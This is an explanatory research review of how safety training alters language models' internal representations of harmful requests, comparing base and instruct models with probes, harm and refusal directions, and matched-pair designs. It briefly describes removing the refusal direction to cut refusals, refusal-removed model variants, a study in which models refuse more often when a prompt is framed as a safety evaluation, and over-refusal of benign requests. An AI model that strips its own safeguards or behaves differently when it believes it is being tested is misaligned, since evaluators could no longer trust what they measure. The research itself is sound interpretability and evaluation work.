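# How safety training changes a language model's internal representation of harmful requests

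## Base models, safety training and internal representations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Developers turn one into a chat assistant in two phases. During pre-training, the network learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, mostly taken from web pages. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. During post-training, the developer trains the base model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. The result is an instruct model. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests.

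A base model and its post-trained version respond differently to the same harmful request, so post-training must have changed something inside the network. It may have changed how the network represents the request, meaning the pattern of numbers the request produces inside it. Or pre-training may already have produced a pattern that distinguishes harmful requests, and post-training only taught the model to refuse when that pattern appears. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, notes that a model that recognises harm but fails to refuse needs a different repair from one that never recognises it, and that the two failures can't be distinguished from outputs alone.

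### From base model to instruct model

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models give the most complete view of the training stages, because the institute publishes the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 7B, which has about seven billion parameters, was trained on 4.05 trillion tokens before post-training. The last part of this training, called mid-training, took 5–10% of the computation and used a richer mix of text: selected web pages, encyclopedias, mathematics, and a collection of instructions with answers that made up about a sixth of the tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach for the next generation, used expressly to prepare the model for post-training. Base models of this kind have therefore been trained on millions of instructions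 and answers before they are trained to be assistants.

Pre-training can also include safety data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) split the final window of pre-training into branches, including a safety branch, and then gave every branch identical post-training. A model that has not yet been post-trained may therefore already have been trained on safety data.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce desired responses to example prompts. The desired response is a refusal for a harmful prompt and a normal answer for a benign prompt that merely looks harmful. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, roughly 5%, came from three safety collections. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), more safety SFT made models safer but eventually also made them refuse more benign requests, which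 researchers call over-refusal.

The next stage trains the model on comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards responses that score well. Preference optimisation omits the reward model. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one; ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) is a variant. Safety prompts made up about 10% of the DPO prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, but the preferred response to a safety prompt is not necessarily the safer one. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, but not for harmlessness. In many of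 the Olmo 3 pairs, the preferred response was simply the one from the larger model.

Some developers add a final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check. OLMo 2's tasks were mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. Rewarding correct mathematical answers provides no information about harm. Olmo 3 Instruct trained on general chat, mathematics and code.

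The developers' own safety scores show where in this sequence the safe behaviour arrives. Higher is safer:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

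Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the two reports give different scores (93.3 and 91.1) for the same finished OLMo 2 7B model. In the first five rows, SFT produces nearly all of the improvement, and the later stages mostly lower the score slightly. The Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, starts much lower and improves at each stage.

Neither table of scores includes the base model, but *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a base-model score for Olmo 3 7B. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the unsafe rate (the share of answers that gave real help with the harm) was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% for the final Instruct model. The base model did not necessarily refuse the other 61% of requests, because a rambling or useless continuation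 also counts as safe. Among checkpoints that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, one trained only on instruction-following tasks had an unsafe rate of 10.3%, while one trained on general chat rose to 55.7%. The unsafe rate cannot show whether the first had begun to refuse or just wrote answers with little in them.

Researchers can't tell from a refusal rate alone, even a well-measured one, what happens inside a model. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares two models with matched refusal behaviour. One goes directly into safety training, and the other first trains on harmful examples and then gets the same safety training. Models with the same refusal score can differ in their internal access to hazardous concepts and in how they respond to later training. To learn what changed, researchers have to look at the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its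 output.

### Where a request sits inside the network

A transformer, the architecture behind all the models here, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector by itself. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into probabilities for the next token. OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers, so a prompt of twenty tokens yields 640 vectors, one for each layer and position, each containing 4,096 numbers. "The representation of a request" could refer to any of these vectors.

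Position matters because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so a vector can reflect the whole request only at or after the request's last token. Instruct models also use a chat template, with fixed markers that open and close the user's turn and open the assistant's turn. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, read the activations at the markers after the instruction, just before the model begins its reply. A base model has no such template, which is one of several obstacles to comparing it fairly with an instruct model.

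### The prompts

Researchers need both harmful and harmless requests to find what distinguishes them, and many studies use the same few datasets. AdvBench contains 520 direct harmful instructions, HarmBench has 200 standard harmful behaviours, and JailbreakBench has 100 harmful goals. The harmless requests usually come from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

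AdvBench prompts are easy to distinguish from Alpaca prompts, sometimes for reasons unrelated to harm. Llorente-Saguer found that all AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and Alpaca prompts typically do not, so a classifier could separate them almost perfectly using punctuation alone. He removed the final punctuation from every prompt. Vocabulary is a subtler problem, because a harmless request can sound alarming. XSTest contains 250 benign prompts of this kind, such as asking how to kill a computer process, and studies use it to check both for over-refusal and for detectors that react to words instead of intent.

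### Directions, probes and steering

The simplest way to compare the two classes is the difference in means:

**d** = mean(harmful) − mean(benign)

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers instead of 4,096. Two harmful prompts give (6, 3) and (4, 5), and two benign prompts give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The harmful mean is (5, 4) and the benign mean is (1, 1), so the difference between them is **d** = (4, 3). Dividing **d** by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.8, 0.6). An activation's score is its projection onto that direction, which is 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second. The harmful prompts score 6.6 and 6.2, and the benign prompts score 1.6 and 1.2.

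A linear probe also compares a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a cut-off, but training picks the weights that best classify labelled examples. Its results can differ from those of the difference in means, which is the best linear separator roughly only when both classes scatter equally in every direction around their means.

AUROC measures how well such scores separate the classes. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The example has four harmful–benign pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in all four, so the AUROC is 1. If the second harmful prompt had scored 1.4, below the benign prompt at 1.6, the AUROC would be 0.75. Methods with similar AUROCs near 1 can still differ in how many harmful prompts they catch when few false alarms are allowed. Two of Llorente-Saguer's methods averaged 0.975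 and 0.982, but with the threshold set so that only 1% of benign prompts raised a false alarm, they caught 71% and 80% of the harmful ones.

Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores their lengths:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (4, 3) and (3, 4) it is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16°. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a small-looking value of 0.3 may indicate a real relation. However, activations do not fill their space evenly, so this random baseline is too low. Small choices of method also change the cosine a good deal. Llorente-Saguer extracted harm directions from the same instruct models at the same layer in two ways, once by taking the largest value of each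 coordinate across the prompt's tokens and once from the final token alone. The two directions were about 73° apart, yet both separated harmful from benign prompts well.

None of this shows that the model uses the direction, because a probe can pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Steering tests whether the direction has a causal role. The researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, or removes it, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. In the invented example, adding **d** to the benign activation (2, 0) gives (6, 3), which is the activation of a harmful prompt. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the direction matters for refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that, in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about yoga, and removing it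 made them refuse harmful requests much less often.

Directions computed in the same way can represent different things. Llorente-Saguer's harm direction and Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction are both differences in means, but Llorente-Saguer selected his for how well it separates prompts, while Arditi and colleagues selected theirs for its effect on refusal. A model may have separate signals for recognising harm and for refusing.

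### Three ways for a representation to change

"Safety training changed the representation" can mean at least three things:

- Harmful and benign requests become easier or harder to tell apart.
- The direction that separates them moves.
- Later layers use the information differently.

The invented activations show that each can happen alone. Suppose the four above come from a base model, and consider three possible instruct models:

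| Case | Harmful | Benign | **d** | AUROC along its own **d** | AUROC along the base **d** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (6, 3), (4, 5) | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (4, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Separability changes | (9, 7), (1, 1) | (5, 4), (−3, −2) | (4, 3) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Direction moves | (−3, 6), (−5, 4) | (0, 2), (−2, 0) | (−3, 4) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Use changes | (6, 3), (4, 5) | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (4, 3) | 1 | 1 |

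When separability changes, both means and **d** stay the same, but the prompts spread out until harmful and benign ones alternate along a single line, so no linear probe can separate them perfectly any more. A researcher who checked only the cosine between **d** before and after the change would get 1 and report no change.

When the direction moves, every point rotates by 90°. The classes remain as distinct as before, but the base model's direction now separates them no better than chance. If the later layers have rotated to match, the model's answers also stay the same. A milder form of this shift occurs in real models. In the small Gemma-3 model that Llorente-Saguer tested, the instruct version's harm direction was 73° from the base version's. On the instruct model, the base direction reached an AUROC of only 0.92, while the instruct model's own direction scored about 0.98. In the other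 three families he tested, the shift was between 17° and 39° and barely lowered the base direction's AUROC.

If safety training changes only how later layers use the activations at this layer, the activations themselves are identical and no measurement here can find a difference. For example, a later layer might now trigger a refusal whenever the score passes 4, where before the score had no effect. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes something close to this. Simple classifiers on early-layer activations told malicious from normal prompts with over 95% accuracy in both base and instruct models. The models differed in the middle layers, where the researchers converted the activations directly into tokens, as if the network had stopped at that point. The instruct models gave negative or apologetic words for malicious prompts and positive words for normal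 ones, while the base models gave much the same neutral words, such as "answer", for both.

The third meaning depends on which layer is examined. When the model uses early-layer information in a new way, it writes something new into the residual stream, and a probe at a later layer will detect that as a changed representation. The same change therefore counts as a change in use at layer 5 and a change in representation at layer 20, so a claim that safety training did or did not change the representation is incomplete unless it specifies a layer.

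### Three candidate answers

One answer is that safety training creates the representation. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows OLMo checkpoints through post-training, using 60 AdvBench prompts. The direction its method finds in the base checkpoint has a negligible effect on refusal. By the SFT checkpoint, there is a direction that does affect refusal, and the directions at later checkpoints remain closely aligned with the final one. If the representation comes entirely from safety training, probes for harmfulness on a base model should do little better than guessing once the prompts rule out shortcuts such as punctuation.

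Zhou and colleagues take the opposite view, that a model learns ethical concepts from pre-training text and post-training then associates those concepts with refusal. If so, AUROC should be high in base models, the directions should be similar before and after post-training, and steering with the base model's direction should also work in the instruct model.

The remaining possibility is that the base model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety training reorganises that representation. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three training objectives, including SFT and ORPO, on three models of eight or nine billion parameters. Each objective produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the direction separating true from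 false statements stayed highly similar through post-training, while the refusal direction did not. This contrast makes a general disruption of the network an unlikely explanation for the change in the refusal direction. It doesn't show whether training reorganised an existing representation or created a new one, because the cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after training could be low in either case.

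The disagreement arises partly because the studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured whether prompts can be told apart in early layers, while the other three studies measured directions tied to refusal. A model could therefore reuse its representation of harm and still acquire a new one for refusing.

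## How to compare a base model with its instruct version fairly

Any claim about how safety training changed a representation depends on comparing a model that had the training with one that didn't. Researchers usually compare models that a developer has already trained and released, so they can't control what else differs between the two. They also have to choose prompts, token positions and layers, and some of those choices can change the results more than post-training does.

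### Why unrelated models mislead

Suppose a researcher fits one harmfulness probe to a small base model and another to a large instruct model from a different developer, and the instruct model's probe does better. Safety training might explain the difference, but so might the instruct model's size, architecture or pretraining data. The comparison measures only the combined effect of these causes, so it can't separate them.

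A researcher who has all four combinations of size and training can split it. The AUROCs in this table are invented:

| | Base | Instruct | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| Large model | 0.98 | 0.985 | +0.005 |
| Effect of size | +0.03 | +0.025 | |

The small base model and the large instruct model are 0.035 apart, and most of that gap comes from size. Moving from the small base model to the large one accounts for 0.03, and post-training the large model adds only 0.005. If the steps are taken in the other order, post-training accounts for 0.01 and size for 0.025. Comparing the small instruct model with the large base model is even more misleading. The instruct model is 0.02 lower, which might suggest that safety training blurs the distinction between harmful and benign requests, although post-training sharpened it at both sizes.

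Each row of this table is a matched pair. The two models have the same architecture, size and tokeniser, and they also have the same pre-training because the instruct model was trained from the base model. Any difference between them therefore arose after pre-training. Pairs also differ from one another, so a single pair is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general. For example, the harm direction shifted unusually far in Llorente-Saguer's Gemma-3 pair, so that pair alone would have misrepresented his other three model families.

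### What a matched pair leaves mixed

Between the base checkpoint and the finished assistant, a developer typically adds several things at once:

- safety data, such as harmful prompts with refusals;
- general instruction data, which far outweighed the safety data in Olmo 3 Instruct;
- extra training steps, which move the weights whatever the data contain;
- new training objectives, such as preference optimisation.

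Any of these could alter the representation of a harmful request. A model that has learned to treat its input as a message from a user may represent every request differently, harmful or not. If the harm direction differs between the base and instruct models, a researcher can't tell whether training on refusals, recipes or arithmetic changed it.

Better designs separate some of these causes. From the least to the most specific about safety training, they are:

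| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Released matched pair | Post-training as a whole | Which part of post-training mattered |
| Checkpoints from each stage | What each stage added | Which data within a stage mattered, and whether the order did |
| Refusal-removed variant as a third arm | What depends on the refusal behaviour | Which training produced the rest |
| Own training runs with one factor varied | That factor | Whether the result holds at a developer's scale |
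| Own training runs with and without safety data | The safety data | Whether other safety data would act alike |

Checkpoints from each training stage are easy to use where a developer publishes them, but a single stage still changes several things at once. SFT, for example, teaches a model both the chat format and refusals. Each stage also starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so DPO may affect a model that has already had SFT differently from how it would affect a base model.

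The refusal-removed variant doesn't quite fit this ranking because it addresses a different question. Llorente-Saguer included one for each of his four model families. If harmful requests are as easy to detect in the variant as in the instruct model, detection doesn't depend on the refusal behaviour. It may still depend on safety training, since the variant went through the same training before refusal was removed. The removal could also have side effects, and his variants were released by the community, not by the models' developers.

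Researchers who train their own models can start with several copies of one base model and vary a single factor, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* did with the training objective. The most relevant factor here is the safety data. One copy trains on a mixture of instructions and safety examples, while the control trains on the same mixture with the safety examples replaced by an equal number of ordinary ones. Deleting the safety examples without replacing them would also shorten the training. In the invented example, suppose a small control model trained this way reaches an AUROC of 0.958. Then 0.008 of the 0.01 gain came from learning to follow instructions, and 0.002 came from the safety data.

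If the "ordinary" examples in this control came from an existing assistant, some may contain refusals, which the researcher has to find and remove. Such controlled training runs are also expensive, so they are small compared with a developer's own post-training. The released pair, at the other end of the ranking, at least includes the instruct model that people actually use.

Two published ablations (comparisons that add or remove one component) show that a released base model and its instruct version can differ in many ways that are easy to miss. Both ablations measured the models' outputs, not their activations, but the problems they revealed apply to activations as well.

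### Response diversity in Qwen3-14B

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked whether post-training makes a model's answers more alike. The study compared Qwen3-14B-Base with its instruct version on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and both answered each question ten times. A program then grouped answers with a similarity score of 0.4 or more. The score is the number of two-character sequences that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either.

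The base model's ten answers to each question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the instruct model's fell into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruct model. Both models ran with the same 4-bit compression, so that can't explain the difference. Liu attributed the difference to alignment, defined as instruction tuning plus RLHF.

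The matched pair supports part of this. Both models have the same architecture, size and pre-training, so something in post-training changed the answers. Attributing the change to "alignment" is a much narrower claim. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the first two stages of post-training for the largest models aimed at reasoning in mathematics and code. The smaller models, including the 14B, learned by distillation, or training to match the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. Copying one teacher model might well make a model's answers more uniform for that reason alone. Liu concedes that the experiment doesn't separate RLHF from the rest of the pipeline.

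The size of the drop also depends on a setting that has nothing to do with training. The experiments normally cut answers off after 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, Liu raised the limit and counted the instruct model's groups again:

| Token limit | Mean groups out of 10 | All answers in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.02 | 32% |
| 100 | 7.46 | 10% |
| 200 | 8.30 | 8% |

At 200 tokens, the instruct model is not far below the base model's 9.26, though the base model's figure comes from the full 200 questions. Most of the apparent collapse is therefore in the opening words of the answers, perhaps because an assistant tends to begin by restating the question. Liu acknowledges that part of the decline is mechanical, since longer texts have more room to differ, and treats the remaining 8%, or four of 50 questions, as the real effect. Comparing answers by meaning instead of spelling did show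 more uniformity at 200 tokens, with all ten answers in one group for 33.5% of questions, but Liu ran that test on Mistral-7B-Instruct, so it doesn't show what happened in Qwen.

Liu then tried the next design in the ranking, stage checkpoints. Qwen publishes no SFT-only checkpoint for this model, so the study used two other families. The numbers are again mean groups out of ten:

| Family | Base | After SFT | Final model |
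|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 (DPO) |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 (DPO and RLVR) |

Liu identifies DPO as the main cause. In the Zephyr family, however, SFT and DPO lowered the average by nearly the same amount. The evidence for DPO is the number of questions, out of 200, where all ten answers fell into one group. That number rose from zero to three after SFT and to eight after DPO. In the Tülu family, the later training raised the average again and left one such question. Neither family had a drop close to Qwen's 5.68, so there's little reason to think DPO caused it.

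In the same paper, Liu also compares Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (7.27 groups) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (7.87) with an unrelated base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and takes their lower scores as confirmation that alignment is responsible. Using an unrelated baseline probably makes little difference here, because all three base models in the study scored between 9.26 and 9.46, but Liu had to measure the other base models to know that.

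### Evaluation framing in Olmo-3-7B

Measuring refusal in base models raises a different difficulty. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models behave differently when a prompt is presented as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote two wordings for each of 20 items, some harmful and some harmless. Each wording appeared in three framings: an internal safety evaluation, a message from a live user, and a standalone request. They collected seven responses to each version, or 840 per model. One comparison was between Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and its base model.

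The base model's responses averaged 433 tokens and the instruct model's 31. A rule-based refusal score typically searches for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". This works for a short reply from an assistant, and on the instruct model the rules agreed with a language-model judge 97.5% of the time. A base model given the same prompt may ramble, add further instructions or write both sides of a conversation. A refusal phrase somewhere in 433 tokens might belong to an invented character, and its absence doesn't mean the model helped. Burnat and Davidson found the rule-based score uninformative for the base model and relied on the judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for both models:

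| Framing | Refusal, base | Refusal, instruct | Harmful help, base | Harmful help, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 25.7% | 59.3% | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Live user | 36.4% | 55.0% | 20.4% | 7.1% |
| Standalone | 25.7% | 47.5% | 19.6% | 6.4% |

Burnat and Davidson infer that post-training reversed the pattern of refusals, because the base model refused most when the prompt mentioned a live user and the instruct model refused most when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. The base model's result is fairly clear (p = 0.011), but the instruct model's 4-point gap between evaluation and live user could easily be chance (p = 0.141). There is stronger evidence that the instruct model refused more often when the prompt mentioned an evaluation than when the request stood alone (p = 0.007).

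Using a judge removes the crudest scoring problem but introduces others. The judge was told to count an empty reply as a refusal, and about 51% of the instruct model's replies to the harm-leaning items were empty. An empty reply may result from the prompt format as easily as from caution. The judge also had to label every response as a refusal, harmful help, a continuation of the prompt or irrelevant text, with no category for an ordinary answer to a harmless request, such as a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*.

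A second judge, Llama Guard 3, rated the same responses. Its agreement with the first judge was moderate for the instruct model (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and almost nil for the base model (0.04), so the measurement was less dependable for the base model, which was supposed to serve as the baseline. With the second judge's ratings, the two models no longer differed reliably in how the framing affected harmful answers.

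Burnat and Davidson suspect that the preference data caused the pattern, but they did not examine that data, and they say they can't rule out the chat template or the general intensity of safety training. Running the same prompts on the published SFT and DPO checkpoints would at least show in which stage the pattern changed.

### Reading the same thing from both models

Researchers can avoid scoring rambling 433-token outputs by probing a model's activations before it generates any text. They still have to choose a prompt format, because only the instruct model has a chat template. If they give each model its usual format, the inputs differ, but if they use the same format for both, it will be unfamiliar to one of them.

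Llorente-Saguer gave all his models raw requests for the main comparison, then measured the effect of the chat template in the four instruct models. Reading the final token in both cases, he found that the template raised the mean AUROC from 0.972 to 0.993. The share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 69% to 91%. When all the models received raw requests, the AUROC of his best method differed by at most 0.013 between versions of the same model. A researcher who used raw requests for the base model and templated ones for the instruct model could therefore find a gain of about 0.02 even if post-training had not changed how the model processes the request itself. Using raw requests for both removes that error but may understate how well harmful requests can be detected in the instruct model. The safest course is to run both models in both formats and check whether the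 conclusion holds.

The template also changes the final token from the end of the request's last word to a marker that the instruct model has learned to treat as the start of its reply. Llorente-Saguer avoided having to pick a token position by taking the largest value of each coordinate across all the tokens, but the resulting vector combines numbers from different tokens and may never occur in the network.

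The choice of layer needs similar care. In the three small Qwen2.5 models that Llorente-Saguer tested, which have 24 layers, the difference in means separated the classes with AUROCs below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20. A method based on angles stayed above 0.95 over the same layers. Anyone who used only the difference in means at layer 12 would have reported a weak representation of harm, even though the information was available at that layer.

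The best layer also varies with the format and the token position, so Llorente-Saguer chose it each time by AUROC on 100 prompts that he used neither to fit the direction nor to test it. Choosing the layer on the test prompts would inflate every model's score, probably most for the noisiest model. A test of whether a direction moved has to use the same layer in both models, because the cosine between a direction at layer 7 and one at layer 11 mixes the effect of training with the effect of depth.

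AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and Alpaca prompts don't, and this difference alone separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, better than most probes. A probe that reads the final token of a raw request may be reading the full stop itself. This shortcut is especially misleading when comparing base and instruct models. Both can represent a full stop, so a probe that relies on punctuation will score near 1 on both, and the researcher will conclude that safety training left the representation of harm intact.

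Stripping the punctuation removes this difference. Testing on other datasets also helps. None of the HarmBench or JailbreakBench prompts ended in punctuation, so a probe that relied on it would fail there. Neither step controls for differences in vocabulary, so researchers also need to compare the probe with classifiers that use only the prompt's words.

### Instruction data in "base" models

All of these comparisons rely on the base model not having already had some of the instruct version's additional training. That's doubtful for many current models, and Qwen is the best-known case because so many studies use it.

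The pre-training data for Qwen3-14B-Base, the "unaligned" model in Liu's comparison, included trillions of tokens written by Qwen2.5 models, among them question-and-answer texts and instructions. The developers also labelled over 30 trillion tokens for safety and other qualities, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. They had already added high-quality instruction data to the first Qwen models' pre-training to improve performance on new tasks (*Qwen Technical Report*, 2023). For Qwen2.5, they used Qwen2's instruct models to score and filter the pre-training text, and a 72-billion-parameter instruct model to write some of it (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024).

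Some researchers conclude that models with instruction data in their pre-training aren't base models in the usual sense, and that when one refuses a harmful request, it is reproducing refusals from earlier assistants. Others reply that these models still learned only by predicting text, and that ordinary web pages contain many examples of people declining to help. Instruction data also needn't include refusals. For example, a translation request followed by the translation teaches a model nothing about harm. Outsiders can't settle this question for Qwen because they can't search its pre-training data.

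How much the uncertainty matters depends on the result. Instruction data in pre-training should make a base model more like its instruct version, so this contamination doesn't undermine a study that finds a large difference between the two. Liu's base model, for example, gave highly varied answers despite its pre-training data. Contamination is a problem for a study that finds the harm direction was already in place before post-training, because the model might have learned to recognise harm from ordinary text or from the output of models that had already been through safety training.

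The mid-training text for OLMo 2's base models also includes instruction data, which comes from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. But Walsh and colleagues list and publish this data, and they release thousands of intermediate checkpoints. The 7B model's first 3.9 trillion training tokens came from web pages, code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedias, with no instruction collection among the sources. A researcher can therefore test a checkpoint from the end of that stage alongside the finished base model and the instruct model.

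If the early checkpoint already separates harmful from benign requests, neither FLAN nor post-training created that ability. Chatbot transcripts in the web pages could still explain it, but researchers can search the data for them. A change between the early checkpoint and the finished base model would be harder to interpret, because mid-training also added synthetic mathematics and a richer selection of web text.

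## What probes find in base models and their instruct versions

In most of the matched pairs that researchers have tested, probes for harmful requests score within a few hundredths as well on the base model as on the instruct model, and a probe fitted to the base model usually still works on the instruct model. This suggests that safety training doesn't create the ability to distinguish harmful requests. It's less clear that these probes detect harm, because on the most popular datasets a classifier given only the words does just as well.

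### Twelve small models

Llorente-Saguer tested a base model, an instruct model and a refusal-removed variant from each of four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (0.8 billion), Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 (about one billion each). He fitted every direction on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 benign ones from Alpaca. He then tested each direction on other prompts from those two datasets and on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest, which he had not used for fitting.

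He compared the difference in means with an optimised direction that starts from it. For each of the 10,000 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, the method takes the gap between their scores and squashes it to a number between 0 and 1. The average of these numbers is a smooth approximation of AUROC, so a program can turn the direction in small steps to raise it. The two directions ended up only 9° apart on average. Across the 12 models, the difference in means had a mean AUROC of 0.975 and the optimised direction 0.982:

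| Family | Base | Instruct | Refusal-removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.980 |

The versions within a family differ by at most 0.013, and post-training has no consistent effect. Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 gain about 0.01, Qwen3.5 loses 0.008, and Qwen2.5 hardly changes.

Scores for the difference-in-means direction varied more, by up to 0.029 within a family, but most of that variation comes from the choice of layer. In Qwen3.5, layer 10 did best on the layer-selection prompts for the base model, and the direction scored 0.987 there. Layer 22 did best for the instruct model and the refusal-removed variant, with scores of 0.964 and 0.958. At layer 10, all three versions scored between 0.984 and 0.987.

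The refusal-removed variants of Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 score within 0.003 of their instruct models. The Qwen variants score 0.007 and 0.005 lower than theirs, which is more than the maximum difference of 0.003 that Llorente-Saguer reports for the refusal-removed variants. All of these gaps are small, so detection in these models depends little on refusal behaviour.

A random direction scored between 0.54 and 0.74 at separating harmful from benign prompts, depending on the model, so some of the separation is not specific to a harm direction. The two sets of prompts must differ in many ways.

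### Using the base model's direction on the instruct model

To find out how far the harm direction had moved, Llorente-Saguer applied each base model's difference in means to the instruct model's activations (forward transfer), at the layer he had chosen for the base model. In this table, "caught" is the share of harmful prompts detected at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Family | Angle between directions | AUROC, instruct model's own direction | AUROC, base direction | Caught, own direction | Caught, base direction |
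|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 82.1% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 75.1% | 17.5% |

Gemma-3's AUROC understates how poorly the base model's direction transfers to the instruct model, because the share of harmful prompts caught falls from 75.1% to 17.5%. Transfer from the instruct model to the base model fails similarly, with an AUROC of 0.888 and 17.9% caught. Each model's own direction works well, so post-training moved the direction without destroying the separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

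The other 73° angle in the same study is the average angle between two ways of reading a single instruct model, and is unrelated to the Gemma-3 angle.

In all four families, the harm direction was slightly further from the base model's in the refusal-removed variant than in the instruct model. In Gemma-3, the angle went from 73° to 74°. Since removing refusal did not turn the direction back, the refusal behaviour itself may not have caused the original turn. This is only weak evidence, because removing refusal leaves most of the effects of post-training in place.

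These are very small models, so Llorente-Saguer repeated the comparison on Qwen3.5 models with two, four and nine billion parameters. The angles stayed between 16° and 18°, and the base direction scored within 0.008 of the instruct model's own. The share of harmful requests caught fell most in the 4B model, from 90.7% to 81.3%. He did not test a larger Gemma-3, so it isn't clear whether the shift occurs across that family or only in the one small model.

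### An earlier study in which base models did better

In an earlier study, Llorente-Saguer's *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), base models scored slightly higher than instruct models. The method was fitted without harmful prompts, by finding the direction along which the final-token activations of 200 Alpaca prompts varied most. It then measured the angle between each new prompt's activation and that direction, and flagged prompts whose angle was unusual for a benign prompt. On the task of separating AdvBench prompts from other Alpaca prompts, the base models scored 0.964 (Qwen3.5) and 0.959 (Qwen2.5), and the corresponding instruct models scored 0.950 and 0.942.

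The results suggest that post-training made harmful requests slightly harder to detect, but punctuation may have affected the measurements. The method uses the final token's activation, and the paper doesn't mention removing the full stops from AdvBench's prompts. If the full stops stayed in, all the harmful activations came from the same token. That would explain why the harmful prompts' angles were five to nine times less spread out than those of the benign prompts, and why the method separated AdvBench from XSTest perfectly in all six models. Llorente-Saguer suspected that AdvBench's narrow sentence template caused the tight clustering.

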